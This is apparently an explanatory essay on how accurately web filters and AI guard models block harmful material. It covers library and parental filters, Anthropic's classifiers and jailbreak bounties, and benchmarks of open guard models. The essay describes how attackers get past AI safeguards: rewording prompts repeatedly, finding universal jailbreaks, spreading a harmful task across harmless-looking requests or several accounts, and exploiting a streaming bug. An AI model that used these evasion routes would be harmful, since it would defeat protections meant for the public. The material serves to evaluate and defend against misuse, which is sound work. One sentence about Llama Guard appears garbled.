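In December 2000 the United States passed the Children's Internet Protection Act, which required schools and libraries to use filters in order to receive certain federal funds. Libraries, their users and website publishers sued over the rules for libraries. *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling* (2002), from the United States District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, examines four attempts to measure the filters' accuracy. The judges gave little weight to two of them because the testers had used keyword searches to choose which websites to test.

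The court found more useful evidence in the work of Cory Finnell, a government witness who studied the logs of three public library systems. In Tacoma, Washington, a filter called Cyber Patrol blocked 836 different websites in August 2001, and Finnell judged 53 of those blocks (6.3%) wrong. In Westerville, Ohio, he judged 27 of Websense's 185 blocks over three days (14.6%) wrong. In Greenville, South Carolina, he judged 5.4% of the N2H2 filter's blocks wrong. The court treated these percentages as minimums because people who knew about the filter may have avoided borderline sites, and because Finnell counted each blocked site once, no matter how many people had tried to visit it.

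Finnell also reported that the filters missed very little. He checked 159 sites that Westerville's filter had let through and found one that it should have blocked, which he counted as 0.6% underblocking. The court rejected this figure because he had divided by the number of sites let through instead of the number of sites in the sample that should have been blocked. This mistake makes almost any filter look good. If 1% of the sites people visit are pornographic, a switched-off filter would score 1% underblocking by Finnell's method, although it misses every pornographic site.

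Benjamin Edelman, a witness for the libraries, took more than 500,000 web addresses, largely from sections of Yahoo's directory unrelated to sex, such as Government. He ran them through four filters and found 6,777 that at least one filter blocked. Reviewers with library training judged about two-thirds of a random sample of these suitable for a library. The suitable sites included a Christian orphanage in Honduras, which Cyber Patrol had listed as sexually explicit, and the home page of a Buddhist nun, which N2H2 had listed as nudity.

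Two-thirds of 6,777 is about 4,500, which is less than 1% of the addresses Edelman tested. He didn't choose the addresses at random, so this is only a rough guide to the overblocking rate. But a filter can block about 1% of acceptable sites while 5% to 15% of its blocks are wrong, so the two sides could cite different numbers without disagreeing about any fact.

Many of the errors came from the way companies built their lists. The court heard that the web was growing by about 1.5 million pages a day, while each company had between eight and a few dozen people to review them. Software found candidate pages by searching for text, so it could miss a page that had only pictures. Reviewers often rated a whole website from its home page. N2H2 classified every page of the news magazine Salon as "Sex, Profanity" because Salon ran a regular column about sex. Companies also seldom rechecked their ratings,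 so a new website could be given the rating of an earlier site at the same address.

Filters that judged content directly made stranger mistakes. Heins and colleagues report that CYBERsitter blocked a news item on Amnesty International's site because of the words "least 21", which came from a sentence about at least 21 people killed or wounded in Indonesia. EyeGuard, which analysed images, blocked any large picture with colours close to white people's skin, including photographs of deserts, but missed black-and-white pornography.

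The court struck down the rules for libraries, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2003.

### What a stricter setting buys

The court explained that reducing one kind of filtering error, missing pornography or blocking other pages, usually increases the other. It gave the example of a filter that blocks every page containing the word "sex", which will miss little pornography but block many other pages. If the filter instead blocks only pages containing "free pictures of people having sex", it will block few other pages but miss much more pornography.

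*See No Evil* (2002), a study by the health research organisation KFF (Kaiser Family Foundation), tested the filters that schools and libraries used most, at three levels of strictness. At the loosest, they wrongly blocked 1.4% of health sites. At the strictest, they blocked 24% but caught only slightly more pornography.

This is partly because a strict setting often blocks additional subjects, such as nudity or sex education, as well as applying the same test more severely. Many of the blocked health pages were probably ones the filter's makers meant to block at that level. The choice of setting therefore matters as much as the technology. InternetNews' *Study: Net Filtering Blocks Useful Content* reports that KFF surveyed 20 school districts and library systems, and that only one of the schools used the loosest setting. N2H2 nevertheless issued a press release calling the study "a major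 victory" for filtering.

An Australian government test in 2001, which Heins and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern between products. The "Mature Teen" setting of AOL, then a large internet provider, blocked about 90% of pornographic sites and 15% of sex education sites. The N2H2 filter at its maximum setting blocked slightly more pornographic sites, about 95%, but also blocked about 40% of sex education sites.

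### Stark's random sample of the web

None of these tests could show how often a filter would go wrong across the web as a whole, because they used only websites that someone had picked or that a library's patrons had visited. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, came closer by using random samples.

He was working for the US Justice Department, which was defending the Child Online Protection Act of 1998. That law would have made commercial websites check visitors' ages before showing material harmful to minors. The department had to show that no less restrictive measure would achieve the law's aim. Filters on home computers were the obvious alternative, so the case depended a good deal on how well they worked.

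According to Stark's notes on the study, *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, the department subpoenaed Google, AOL, MSN and Yahoo. Google resisted, and a court ordered it to hand over a sample of the pages in its search index but none of its users' searches. Stark obtained 50,000 random pages from Google's index in 2006 and about a million from MSN's in 2005. A team at the consultancy CRA International then tried to open and classify about 11,000 of the Google pages and 40,000 of the MSN pages. In both indexes, 1.1% of the pages were adult entertainment.

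The team tested 15 filter settings on the adult pages and on random samples of clean pages, which had no nudity or reference to sex. These are some of the results for Google's index, with the last column calculated from Stark's figures.

| Filter and setting | Adult pages missed | Clean pages blocked | Clean pages blocked for each adult page blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Mature Teen | 8.9% | 22.6% | 22 |
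| MSN Pornography | 16.8% | 19.6% | 21 |
| SafeEyes | 16.2% | 3.3% | 3.5 |
| CyberPatrol Custom | 31.0% | 1.4% | 1.8 |
| Net Nanny Level 2 | 44.0% | 3.3% | 5.3 |
| Norton Default | 60.2% | 1.4% | 3.2 |

The last column depends on the base rate, which here is the share of pages that are adult:

wrong blocks per right block = (1 − base rate) × overblocking rate ÷ (base rate × (1 − underblocking rate))

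Of every 10,000 pages in Google's index, about 110 are adult and 9,890 are clean. AOL's setting, the strictest in the test, catches about 100 of the adult pages but also blocks about 2,235 (22.6%) of the clean ones, or 22 for each adult page caught. Norton's default setting catches only 44 adult pages and blocks about 138 clean ones, or roughly three for each adult page caught.

Norton overblocked only 1.4% of clean pages, but most of its blocks were wrong. The same was true of all 15 filter settings tested on Google's index. The index had 90 clean pages for every adult one, so even a small error rate on clean pages produced more wrong blocks than correct ones.

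The 8.9% figure is a rough estimate because the Google sample contained only about 110 adult pages, of which about ten were missed. But the MSN sample was more than three times as large and gave almost the same result for AOL's setting, with 8.6% of adult pages missed and 23.6% of clean ones blocked.

Stark's results also show a weaker trade-off between missing adult pages and blocking clean ones than the court's example implies. MSN's pornography setting and SafeEyes missed about the same share of adult pages, but MSN's blocked six times as many clean ones. Net Nanny did worse than CyberPatrol on both measures. Making a filter stricter reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better filter can reduce both, so a parent in 2006 could have gained more by changing products than by changing the setting.

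Stark then tested the filters on pages that people were finding through searches. Among the results of a week of searches at AOL, MSN and Yahoo, AOL's setting blocked about 7.6 clean results for every adult result it blocked. Among the results of the 685 most popular searches, it blocked only about 1.1 clean results for every adult one. The share of clean results it blocked was hardly lower, at about 20% for popular searches. But 14.1% of the popular results were adult, compared with 1.1% of the index, so there were far more adult results to block.

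Both sides in court used the study. The Justice Department had commissioned it to get "hard numbers" to support the government's defence of the law, according to Howley's *Stark revelations*. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which was challenging the law, said the numbers supported its case. "Filters are more than 90 percent effective, according to Stark," its lawyer Chris Hansen said during the trial, the Sun Journal reported.

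That was true of AOL's setting, but it also blocked more than a fifth of clean web pages. The government could point to that overblocking, or to the 60% of adult pages that Norton's default setting let through. SafeEyes would have been a fairer example for the ACLU to choose, because it caught 84% of adult pages and blocked about 3% of clean ones, which many parents might have accepted.

### Pornography and everything else

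Later tests suggest that filters became much better at catching pornography. In 2001 researchers working for the European Commission tried ten filters on 4,449 addresses in five languages. Heins and colleagues report that the filters blocked an average of 52% of the pornographic sites, and 67% of those in English. The most effective filter blocked 79%, but it also blocked 73% of the harmless sites about gay and lesbian issues. BetaNews' *Just how effective are parental control products?* (2014) reports that AVG Family Safety and Norton Family each blocked 99% of the pornography in a product test and raised few false alarms. The two tests used different websites, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks, but filters probably did improve.

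Filters have been less accurate on subjects other than pornography. In the Australian test, the AOL setting that blocked about 90% of pornography blocked only about 25% of sites on bomb-making and terrorism. A European Commission test of 26 tools for computers, published in early 2011, found the same weakness. iTnews' *Vista proven an effective net filter by EC tests* reports that every tool missed more than 20% of the harmful material. According to Digital Trends, the tools did well on adult sites but had at least a 20% chance of letting through sites that promoted self-harm. Digital Trends also reports that they did much worse on blogs and social networks than on ordinary websites. In the 2014 product test, the controls built into Apple's iOS 7 blocked 92% of pornography but only 62% of harmful material overall.

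Filters can identify pornographic sites fairly easily because the sites have distinctive words and pictures, and most of their operators want people to find them. But a page about explosives may use the same vocabulary as a chemistry lesson, and a page that encourages anorexia may look like a support group. Most of the harms people fear from AI are closer to these subjects than to pornography.

The European Commission's *Benchmarking of parental control tools for the online protection of children* (2017) describes a larger programme that the Commission funded between 2012 and 2017. In each of four rounds, its contractors tested about 25 tools on 4,000 items in six languages. They stored copies of the web pages on their own servers so that every tool was tested on the same material. For the harmless items, they deliberately chose difficult material, such as sex education, the history of genocide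 and news reports about terrorism. About 40% of the items came from sites where users post their own material.

The benchmark was a good way to compare products, but two-thirds of its items were harmful. A filter with the error rates of AOL's 2006 setting would make one wrong block for every eight correct ones on that list. On Google's index, the AOL setting made 22 wrong blocks for every correct one. A parent who assumed that ordinary browsing had the same mix as the benchmark would greatly underestimate the share of blocks that were wrong.

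Rowe and King (2015) tested filters under more ordinary conditions in *An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers' Web Filters*. The British government had persuaded internet providers to offer every household a filter. Between 2014 and 2015 the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, sent millions of requests through the main providers' connections with the filters on, beginning with the world's 100,000 most popular websites. Rowe and King compared the resulting blocks with a directory of websites that volunteers had sorted by subject, and with each provider's own description of what it blocked.

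The share of addresses that the filters should have blocked but missed ranged from 30% for the mobile network O2 to 82% for the broadband provider TalkTalk. TalkTalk's filter covered the widest range of subjects, including games and social networking, so it didn't necessarily miss 82% of pornography. The volunteer directory might also have listed a website under a heading that the provider's own list didn't use.

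Rowe and King's text gives overblocking as 2% to 6%, but their results table lists false-positive rates of 0.002 to 0.006, or 0.2% to 0.6%, so the percentages in the text appear to be ten times too high. Vodafone's overblocking rate was only about 0.3%, yet just 8% of its blocks were correct by the directory's standard. For BT, the figures were 0.6% and 42%. As in Stark's sample, acceptable sites were so much more common than unacceptable ones that even a tiny error rate produced many mistaken blocks.

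The most recent large test covers a million popular website domains. In *To Block Or Not To Block?* (2025), Liberato, Affinito and colleagues tested three home routers, the program Norton Family and two DNS services, which block sites by domain name. They used the network company Cisco's classification of websites to judge which blocks were right. Parents can use DNS services without installing software on each device, and AV-Comparatives' *DNS Test 2025* (2025) calls these services a practical alternative to older tools.

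Norton Family blocked 74.5% of adult domains, but also 12.7% of education sites and 23.5% of technology sites. OpenDNS FamilyShield blocked 73.5% of adult domains and no more than about 0.2% of sites in most ordinary categories. However, Cisco owns OpenDNS, and the filters were scored against Cisco's site categories, which probably share much of their data with FamilyShield. FamilyShield's large apparent improvement over the filters of 2006 may therefore be overstated.

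The ASUS router is a safer comparison because it relied on a service from a different company, Cloudflare. It blocked 63.8% of adult domains and at most 0.6% of domains in the largest ordinary categories other than entertainment. In Stark's earlier test, CyberPatrol blocked 69% of adult pages but also 1.4% of clean ones. The comparison is rough because Stark sampled individual pages from the whole index, while Liberato and colleagues tested the home pages of popular sites and counted dating sites as adult. It suggests that good filters wrongly block less than they did 20 years ago but still miss perhaps a quarter to a third of what they should catch.

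Inaccurate filters are still on sale. In a test of eight filters and settings on a million domains, the "Child" setting on a Netgear router blocked 5% of adult domains and 28.2% of news sites. A TP-Link router did better by looking for 31 forbidden words, supplied by ChatGPT, in each site's name. It caught 27.7% of adult domains and wrongly blocked very few sites. Only 205 domains were blocked by all eight.

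The filters also still vary a lot by subject. OpenDNS blocked 0.2% of gambling sites and Norton 75.3%, probably because the two companies had different ideas of what a family filter is for. None of the filters did well on the small group of sites promoting hatred or discrimination. Norton blocked 46.1% of them, and no other filter reached 20%.

### From websites to prompts

A school's existing web filter can partly deal with AI. Its blocklist can include the addresses of services that offer refusal-free models, and the gateway can block them as it blocks a gambling site. This works as long as the school wants to block the whole service.

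A list of web addresses doesn't help with a general chatbot that a school wants its pupils to use. Homework questions and ransomware questions go to the same address, so the list can only allow both or block both. N2H2 had the same difficulty with Salon and its column about sex, but it could at least have listed the column's pages separately. A chatbot's answer has no page of its own, and a reviewer can't read it beforehand because the model writes it after the pupil asks. The model may never write it in quite the same words again.

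Modern web filters owe much of their accuracy to the fact that websites usually keep the same address. A company can classify a popular site once, have a person check it, apply the result for millions of customers and correct it when somebody complains. A guard model has to classify each new prompt and answer, usually in a moment and without a person's help. It is more like the text classifiers that the library court heard about in 2002, which learned from examples that people had already sorted. Today's classifiers are much better at understanding language, but the low overblocking rates of list-based filters are not evidence of how well these classifiers work.

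The owner of a pornographic website needs to attract customers and so can't disguise the site too thoroughly, but someone who wants help with a fraud can easily reword a prompt as often as necessary and learn from each refusal. A test on a fixed list of harmful prompts doesn't capture these repeated attempts, much as Finnell's logs didn't capture the library visitors who had stopped trying.

Guard models face the same trade-off between blocking harmless prompts and missing harmful ones, since anyone who runs one must decide how suspicious a prompt has to be before the model blocks it. As with web filters, the rarer harmful content is, the more harmless items a guard model blocks for each harmful one, and harmful prompts may be rarer than adult pages were. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a filter with the error rates of SafeEyes, one of the better products in Stark's test, would block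 about 39 harmless prompts for each harmful one. On Google's index, where 1.1% of pages were adult, SafeEyes blocked between three and four harmless pages for each adult one.

The same formula gives a standard for guard models. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful and a guard model catches 90% of the harmful ones, most of its blocks will be right only if it wrongly blocks fewer than about one in 1,100 harmless prompts.

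## How accurate filters on AI prompts and answers are

Some guard models meet that standard and others fall far short. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter that flagged only one request in 2,000 during a month of real traffic. Young (2025) tested ten guard models that anyone can download in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The one with the best overall score wrongly blocked about one harmless prompt in 11.

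The comparison favors Anthropic's filter because it screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while most open guard models try to cover many kinds of harm. But a company hosting an open-weight model can't download Anthropic's filter, so it has to use an open guard model, buy a commercial one or train its own.

### How a guard model works

Most guard models are language models retrained to give a verdict instead of a reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains them. The team first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the guard should block help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A model without refusal training then writes example prompts and answers of both kinds, because a model trained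 to refuse would often decline to write the harmful ones. Software translates, rewords and disguises the examples so that the guard learns to recognise the same request in many forms.

When the team trained the guard without the harmless examples based on the constitution, it caught far fewer attacks at the same rate of false alarms, probably because it learned the boundary between harmful and harmless text less accurately.

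A host can apply a guard at several points. An input guard reads the whole prompt before the main model starts and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. If the estimate is above the host's threshold, the main model never answers. Filtering output is harder because chatbots show their answers as they write them. After each token, Anthropic's output guard estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate goes too high. The user has already seen everything up to that point. In a test on 10,000 answers to attempted attacks, the guard stopped the answer too late in about 1.2% of cases.

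Mistakes in the surrounding software can also defeat an accurate guard. During one of Anthropic's tests, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the guard had flagged an answer.

A filter that checks an answer without its prompt can also mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one. Anthropic's newer filters therefore check the prompt and the answer together as the answer is being generated.

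### Tests of open guard models

Young's test used 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. Most came from public collections, but 145 were new. These are the results for six of the ten guards, with the second column calculated from Young's figures.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 82.0% | 8.8% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
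| WildGuard 7B (Allen AI) | 78.0% | 8.2% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 77.1% | 12.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 57.6% | 35.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 32.2% | 4.1% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 21.8% | 2.7% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard's fall from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones is the most worrying result. It caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and roughly 30% of the harmful new ones, so the fall isn't explained by the share of harmless prompts in each set, which was more than a third of the public prompts and only ten of the new ones. Qwen3Guard may have seen some of the public prompts in training or learned to recognise their style, but Young can't tell which.

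The new prompts were also unusually hard to classify. In one, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get into the vendor database. An employee might ask the same thing honestly, so letting it through is arguably not a mistake. Young wrote only a few new prompts and included the kinds of attack that seemed likely to work. A host should expect a guard to do worse on unfamiliar prompts than on a public benchmark, but probably not always by 57 points.

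Young recommends choosing guards whose scores fall least, such as the small Llama Guard 3. I would be a poor bargain for most hosts.

It blocked more than a third of the harmless prompts, and its 51% score on the new prompts is about what random guessing would achieve. In 13.6% of its responses, NVIDIA's guard carried out the request instead of classifying it, and IBM's guard did the same in 11.1%.

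Results also depend heavily on the test. Young found the larger Llama Guard models and ShieldGemma much too permissive, but *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guards on prompts, answers and the written reasoning that some models produce first, found that ShieldGemma and an older Llama Guard blocked large amounts of safe material. The instructions that testers give a guard may explain part of the difference. In Young's test, rewording them changed the smaller ShieldGemma's accuracy from 49% to 69%, but changed Qwen3Guard's by only one point.

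Young didn't test Llama Guard 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, tests both alongside its own guards, so the comparison isn't independent. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its flags that are right. In English, Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 points below a 4-billion-parameter guard a third of its size, and it fell further behind in five other languages. The paper's larger guard came within a point of Qwen3Guard in all of these languages, so good results outside English are possible. However, five languages are weak evidence about those with less text to train on.

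*Exstill* also reports false alarm rates on 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous. Its own guards flagged 7.2% and 14.9% of them, two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 72.7% and 82.2%, and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5%. Ordinary users rarely write such prompts, but a hospital's security analyst might write them every day.

The result for gpt-oss-safeguard depends partly on the policy it is given. *AprielGuard* (2025), which compares several guards, notes that the model comes without a default policy, so its testers had to supply one. A stricter or vaguer policy could produce a very different score from the same weights. Cisco has also published attack rates for this model, but it tested the model as a chatbot, so those figures don't measure its accuracy as a filter.

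### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence that a filter can withstand determined attackers. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. Participants had to obtain answers to ten questions related to weapons. About 183 people actively took part, and the team estimates they spent more than 3,000 hours trying.

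None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards, and none matched that model's level of detail on more than five. But the filter was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to sell.

The team then built a more practical filter aimed only at chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated attacks, some of which used methods missing from its training, from 86% to less than 5%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the 5,000 tested, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a general chemistry test but 26% of those in a graduate-level one.

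These results are impressive, but people spent thousands of hours attacking one filter, while the low refusal rate comes from another. Further testing soon found weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack a first-generation filter set to a realistic strictness and found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts. Four were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours to find.

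An attacker who gets past the filter may still receive a wrong answer, because disguising a request can make the main model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right, but one method of attack reduced that to 32% and another to 49%. Better methods could reduce accuracy less.

The 2026 version works in two stages. First, a probe runs a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes, which takes almost no extra computing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate guard, and the system combines the two scores to decide what to block. Because the probe doesn't block anything by itself, many false alarms are acceptable at this stage. The whole system needs about 3.5% as much computing as the first-generation filter. A company hosting an open-weight model, which has access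 to the same kind of numbers, could build a probe too, but Cunningham and colleagues tested theirs only on Claude.

People found one serious failure in this system and no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. That is encouraging, but one failure is too few for a firm comparison with the first-generation filter. At that filter's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four serious failures on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. Outside experts using automated tools and a lot of effort had also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, after the bounty hunters had failed to find any.

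Most of the reduction in false alarms came before the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the first-generation filter refused only 0.073% of traffic.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the public gets Fable 5, which has classifiers that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Mythos 5 is the same model without the hacking safeguards, and only a small number of approved organisations can use it.

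When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests. False alarms do less harm under this setup, because a customer with a harmless question still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

The arrangement resembles what Hartford wanted, with one model and different rules for different users. However, Anthropic keeps the weights, so customers can't remove the classifiers. Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests, so Fable 5 doesn't show how well a filter works alone.

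More than 1,000 hours of paid attacks before launch produced no universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted foreigners' access to both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationalities quickly enough, so it shut both models down for everyone.

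Access returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because much weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it says government researchers agreed that the safeguards were very strong. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms on ordinary coding.

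Anthropic's biology filter is an example of how a better classifier can improve on a stricter setting. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. In August it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

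At launch, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% in the weapons study, because Anthropic gave only an upper limit and a session can contain many requests. But questions about fixing and attacking software overlap much more than questions about cooking and nerve gas, so a filter for hacking will raise more false alarms or miss more harmful requests.

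Even these hacking classifiers leave out a lot. Anthropic says they exclude fraud and scams that don't involve malicious software, so the office worker's email asking bank customers for their passwords would probably not trigger them. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects.

### False alarms and repeated tries

When harmful prompts are rare, even an accurate filter can flag far more harmless prompts than harmful ones, as can happen with web pages. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million prompts, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 5,000 harmless ones, or about 53 for each harmful prompt it catches.

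At the error rates Young measured, Qwen3Guard would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for every harmful request it caught. A filter that flagged only 0.05% of all requests and still caught 95 of the 100 harmful ones would raise about four. A host could ask people to check flags at the second rate, but not at the first.

Repeated tries raise the chance of success here, as they do with orders for dangerous DNA. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, then

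chance of at least one success in 20 tries = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Real attackers benefit from repeated tries. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past models' safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have had about a 7% chance of success. The figures come from the models' developers and concern prompt injection, where the attacker writes inputs designed to override a model's safeguards.

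In practice, attempts aren't independent. Somebody who sends the same blocked prompt 20 times will probably fail every time, while somebody who learns from each failure may improve. The calculation therefore overestimates how often careless users get past the filter and may underestimate how often skilled ones do.

Closing accounts reduces an attacker's chance of success much more. If the host closes an account the first time the filter flags it, the attacker succeeds only if the first attempt gets through, which has a 5% chance. If the host waits for three flags, the chance is about 14%. The attacker can open another account, but is then limited by the number of accounts they can get, and the host can make accounts harder to get by asking for payment or proof of identity.

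A host can't safely close accounts after one flag, because nearly all of the flagged users would be innocent. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, someone who sends 100 of them a month would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm that month. The chance of three or more would be only 1.4%, so waiting for a third flag would be safer, but this assumes that false alarms are random. A chemist or security analyst whose work keeps setting off the filter would soon lose the account, so someone should review the requests before the host closes it.

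Many harmful projects also need more than one good answer, which helps the defender. Sharma and colleagues give an example in which each step of a project succeeds 95% of the time with help from an unprotected model and 77% of the time with help from a filtered one. After ten steps, the chance of completing the project is about 60% without the filter and 7% with it. They present this only as an illustration, and it doesn't account for users who notice a mistake and ask again.

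A patient attacker may avoid sending anything that looks harmful. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested models on 50 dangerous biology questions that they usually refused. GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, and 50.6% of the time when each task was spread over several harmless-looking requests. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the right answers were probably guesses, but guessing can't explain most of the increase.

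Brown and colleagues got promising results with defences that examine all of an account's requests together. Anthropic now keeps records of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks of this kind. An attack is harder to detect when the attacker divides the requests among several accounts.

### When the main model has no refusals

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter catches 95%. If the two fail independently, together they let through 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. Without refusal training, the filter alone lets through 5%, ten times as much. To make up for the missing training, it would have to catch 99.5% of harmful requests.

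Removing the refusals does less harm if the two safeguards tend to fail on the same requests. In the extreme case, every request that gets past the filter would also have got past the refusals. Both safeguards together would then let through 5%, the same as the filter alone.

Guards and chat models probably make many of the same mistakes, because developers often train them on similar examples and a misleading prompt that makes a request look innocent can fool both. In Young's test, 291 prompts, most of them disguised harmful requests, defeated at least seven of the ten guards. If the guards had made their mistakes independently, only about 140 of the harmful prompts would have defeated that many. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between their probe and a separate guard than between two separate guards, which helps explain why adding the probe worked better than adding another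 guard.

Sharma and colleagues come closest to measuring what refusals add to a filter. In a sample of prompts from their bounty programme, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a version of Claude without refusal training and 14% against the normal version. Adding an input guard cut this to 2%, and adding an output guard as well cut it to 0.5%. The success rate was low even with no safeguards because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to get past the filter.

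On these prompts, refusal training contributed very little. If the filter had worked equally well without it, about 0.6% of attacks would have succeeded instead of 0.5%. But Sharma and colleagues appear to have put the filter only around the normal version, and neither they nor Cunningham and colleagues report a result for a filter on the version without refusals. The prompts also came from people paid to defeat Claude, so they are weak evidence about casual users, whom refusals stop much more often.

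The original GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests in Anthropic's test. In Young's test, the ten open guards missed an average of 8% to 24% of the harmful prompts in a well-known public collection, depending on the subject. An average open guard in front of a refusal-free model might therefore let through about as many plainly worded harmful requests as the original GLM-5.3 does, or somewhat more. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts, and the best guards would miss fewer than the average.

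A direct test would put the same guard in front of an open-weight model and a copy altered to remove its refusals, then count the harmful answers that get through from each. The result could go either way. An attacker with no refusals to overcome could concentrate on the filter, but a model without refusals may also answer more explicitly, which would make its answers easier for an output guard to recognise. Anyone with enough hardware could run this test, and Anthropic could run it on Claude because it already makes versions of its models without safeguards for evaluations.

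## How many people get round blocks, and whether exposure falls

Even an excellent guard model has no effect on people who switch to a service it doesn't monitor. Few governments have tried to block AI services, and those blocks are recent, so the best evidence on how many people get round them comes from blocks on pornography, social media and pirated films.

Some researchers count the people who could get round a block, and others count those who have. Neither number measures how much less of the blocked material people see.

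Since July 2025, websites in Britain have had to use reliable age checks, such as estimating a visitor's age from a photograph, to keep children away from pornography and other harmful material. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by the communications regulator Ofcom, cites surveys in which 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get round such checks and 5% said they had done so in the past year. Although so few reported getting round the checks, reported exposure did not fall. In late 2025, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds remembered seeing something harmful online in the previous four weeks, compared with 70% that spring, before the checks began.

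Many children never faced a check, which explains much of the result. Several large social media platforms guess users' ages from their behaviour, and Ofcom has serious doubts about whether this works. A child misclassified as an adult can see harmful posts without evading anything. The survey question also counted a child who saw one harmful post the same as a child who saw fifty, so exposure could have become less frequent without changing the 73%.

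### Britain's age checks

Estimates of evasion depend heavily on what counts as an age check. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 for the British government, found that 39% had got round an age check and another 14% had tried and failed. Most of the successes seem to have involved older checks, where a child ticks a box or types in a false date of birth. Only 10% of all the children had got past a check by changing their apparent location, as a VPN does. So the 39% and Ofcom's 5% can both be right, though both depend on children admitting what they did.

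More children avoided checks than got past them. In the same survey, 53% said they had deliberately picked a website, app or game to sidestep a check, including 37% who had picked one because it had no check. Switching sites avoids the filter just as using a VPN does, so a circumvention rate based only on VPN use will be too low.

Ofcom also tracked the devices of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026. In a given month, 8% of them visited a pornography site, and half of those visited only sites with age checks. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, so many of these children probably met a check and left. Among the five children who visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier one, before the checks, visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. But one of them, a 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub, went on to visit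 25 different pornography sites. Five children are far too few to give a rate, but the pattern fits Ofcom's conclusion from its wider evidence that the checks work on individual sites but not yet across the whole sector.

Adults changed their habits too. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reports that Pornhub had 31% fewer British visitors in August 2025 than in July. Ofcom looked at 17 sites that had never introduced age checks and found that ten had gained traffic. One went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000.

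Traffic figures can exaggerate the fall, because someone using a VPN may appear to be in another country. Ofcom first reported that VPN use doubled to about 1.5 million and then dropped to 900,000 by November, which made the surge look brief. Its newer estimate, from a different data supplier, shows use staying high, with 2.2 million people in Britain now using a VPN app each day, up from 1.2 million before the checks.

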